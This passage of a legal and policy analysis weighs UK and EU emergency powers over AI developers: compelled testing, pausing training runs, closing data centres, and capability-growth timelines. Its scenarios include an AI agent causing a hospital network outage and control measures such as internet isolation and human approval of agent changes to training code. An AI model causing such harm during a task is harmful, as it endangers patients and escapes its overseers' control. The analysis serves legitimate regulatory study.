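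A refusal is good evidence that voluntary access has limits, but it does not prove that compulsion was the only remedy, because the company might have agreed to a later date, a secure room or a different tester. A careful authority would offer those terms with a short deadline and compel the company only if it still refused. The December evidence would probably make a compulsory test of a named model proportionate in the EU, where the power exists. The case would be strong if the doubling were confirmed, and stronger after the hospital outage, when testers could look for the specific behaviour that caused the damage.

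Distance is less of a problem for testing than for most other measures, because the AI Office can require access through a model's programming interface and examine a model in Texas from Brussels. The American government is a more serious obstacle. In 2026 it used an export control order to make Anthropic suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had to disable the models for everybody because it could not separate American users from the rest. A similar order could interrupt a European evaluation and force the company to disobey either the American or the European authorities.

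### Suspending one training run

A suspension would make the company bear the financial cost of the authority's uncertainty. For example, a hypothetical run using 50,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour, would use $2.4 million of computing a day. Suspending it for 30 days would leave about $72 million of computing idle, unless the company used the chips for something else. Losing a month's lead over competitors might cost the company more.

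The authority would have to explain how stopping one run reduced the danger. If the danger came from the whole industry speeding up, a suspension would do little because rivals would continue. The authority would also have to justify singling out one company, as in *Bank Mellat*. It would have a much better explanation if the danger came from a fault in one model that its successor was about to inherit. A suspension would probably be disproportionate on the December evidence. If the doubling were confirmed, the authority would need an evaluation that had found a fault in a particular model. After the hospital outage, it would need evidence linking the agent's behaviour to the next run.

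Milder measures would often be enough. The company could finish training but not use the new model in its own research until somebody had tested it. It could require a person to approve each change that its agents proposed to the training code. It could also cut the agents off from the internet, as OpenAI did before it resumed training in the autumn. An authority that ordered a full suspension would have to explain why none of these measures was enough. Not having had time to find out would be a good reason for days, but not for months.

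Emergency regulations could stop the run if it were in Britain, but not if it were in the United States. Article 15 would not help there, since the European Court of Human Rights notes that a derogation does not cover measures outside the territory to which it applies. If the model were intended for the EU market, the Commission could in principle treat a pause as mitigation, request one, and fine the company for ignoring the request. But it would be relying on the company's wish to sell in Europe, and a developer that expected the run to give it a decisive lead might accept the fine or give up the market.

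### Shutting a data centre

Shutting a whole data centre would be the hardest of the four to justify, because most of the people affected would have nothing to do with the danger. If ministers did so after the hospital outage to protect those hospitals, they could disable others that rely on the same data centre.

A narrower measure would nearly always be available. Mondaq points out that the simplest kill switch is to disconnect a user from the data centre, and that a technology company can shut down its own services remotely even when they run in Britain. Engineers could also block the agent's account, isolate the servers it was using or cut their connection to the internet. Shutting down the data centre would be proportionate only if these measures had failed or would clearly take too long, and the agent was running there and still causing serious harm. Neither the December evidence nor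 the confirmed doubling comes close to meeting these conditions.

Sobel's amendment would have made the narrower options more practical because, according to the text in Vaz, its rules on shutdown equipment covered data centres used for training as well as those that serve customers. One reason to want this equipment is that an authority would find it harder to justify closing a whole building that had it.

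Emergency regulations could close a data centre in Manchester but not one in Texas, and the AI Act has no power aimed at buildings. The government's objection about limited reach is a good argument against closing a British data centre to slow American research, but it does not apply if the aim is to stop an attack coming from that data centre. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports that officials also said any further measure would have to be proportionate. The same shutdown could pass that test if the aim were to stop an attack and fail it if the aim were to slow American research.

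The American export control order, which applied to a company within US territory, took two leading models away from British and European users as well as American ones. None of the European powers could do this. Britain also has export controls, but they are designed to keep British technology from leaving the country and would not affect a model trained in the United States.

### Seven days, thirty days and three months

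People who want faster powers often point to how quickly AI improves while officials deliberate. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling in under five months. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, or about 143 days, that length grows by a factor of roughly 2^(*t*/143) in *t* days.

The measure grows by about 3 per cent in the seven days Parliament has to approve emergency regulations, and by about 16 per cent over the regulations' maximum life of 30 days. The Commission must give a company at least ten working days to respond before taking most actions under Article 93, and the measure grows by about 7 per cent in those two weeks.

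The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue before making a request. The European Commission's text of Article 93 sets no time limit for the dialogue, so three months is an assumption. The measure would grow by about 55 per cent during a dialogue of that length. If the evaluation before the dialogue took another two months, the measure would have slightly more than doubled by the time the Commission made a request.

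If the longest hacking task a model can complete would take a skilled person 20 hours, on this trend the limit would be 20.7 hours after a week, 23.1 hours after 30 days and 31.1 hours after three months.

The confirmed doubling in the pace of research might make the trend steeper. If it halved the measure's doubling time, which is close to the worst case for a single doubling of pace, the measure would grow by 7 per cent in a week, 34 per cent in 30 days and 142 per cent in three months. The faster pace could also leave the trend unchanged, since some of the speed-up may already be included in what AISI measured.

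On either assumption, the seven-day vote does not delay a government, because emergency regulations take effect before Parliament votes, and 3 per cent is probably less than the measurement error. Ministers can also act beyond the 30-day limit by making new regulations if the conditions still hold. An open-ended dialogue is a more serious delay, but it is optional, so the Commission can skip it. The Commission can also set its own deadline for the dialogue and restrict the model in the meantime if the evidence is good enough.

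These percentages are a poor guide to how much more harm to expect. A trend line joins separate models released weeks or months apart, and a model already on sale does not become 3 per cent more capable every week. In any given week there may be no new model, or one far better than the last.

Harm also depends on how secure the target is. Suppose that breaking into a hospital's network takes 24 hours of skilled work. The model that manages 20.7 or 23.1 hours probably fails, and the one that manages 31.1 hours probably succeeds, so a 55 per cent rise in capability takes the hospital from fairly safe to exposed. If the hospital has meanwhile improved its security so that the attack takes 40 hours, the same rise makes little difference. Somebody must also want to attack the hospital, or an agent must have a reason to, and the model must have internet access.

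Harm can also rise without any improvement in the agent, as it would every day that doctors went without the prescription system after the hospital outage. A minister could justify acting within hours of that outage. In the confirmed doubling, the minister's only evidence would be a rising curve, and they would need to know what new kind of damage the next increase would make possible.

### The three regimes against the three sets of facts

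The results in the table are inferences from the wording and the older cases, and they assume that the developer sells the relevant model in the EU.

| Regime and standard of evidence | December evidence | Confirmed doubling, no harm | Hospital outage | Who decides and who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Act: minister "satisfied" that there is an emergency, with an urgent need for new law | Probably closed. AI-assisted hacking may threaten a listed harm, but Parliament has time to legislate | Probably closed, unless a known date leaves only days to prevent a listed harm | Open for measures against the outage. Open for measures against training only with evidence of a link | Ministers decide. Parliament and the High Court review |
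| Article 15: government reasonably infers an actual or imminent threat to the life of the nation | Probably closed. No imminent danger to organised national life | Probably closed, for the same reason | Doubtful for one regional outage, stronger if it spreads. Derogation probably unnecessary | National government decides. National courts and then Strasbourg review |
| AI Act, information and evaluation: no proof of danger for questions about compliance; grounds to investigate for an evaluation | Open | Open, with a stronger case for evaluation | Open and urgent | Commission and AI Office decide. EU courts review |
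| AI Act, mitigation: "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation | Closed until the AI Office completes an evaluation | Open only if an evaluation finds a systemic risk, not merely fast research | Still needs an evaluation, though the outage would help to support the concern | Commission decides. EU courts review |
| AI Act, restriction or recall: "necessary and appropriate", with the need for an evaluation disputed | Hard to defend | Hard to defend without an evaluation | Temporary restriction probably lawful before an evaluation is complete | Commission decides. EU courts review |
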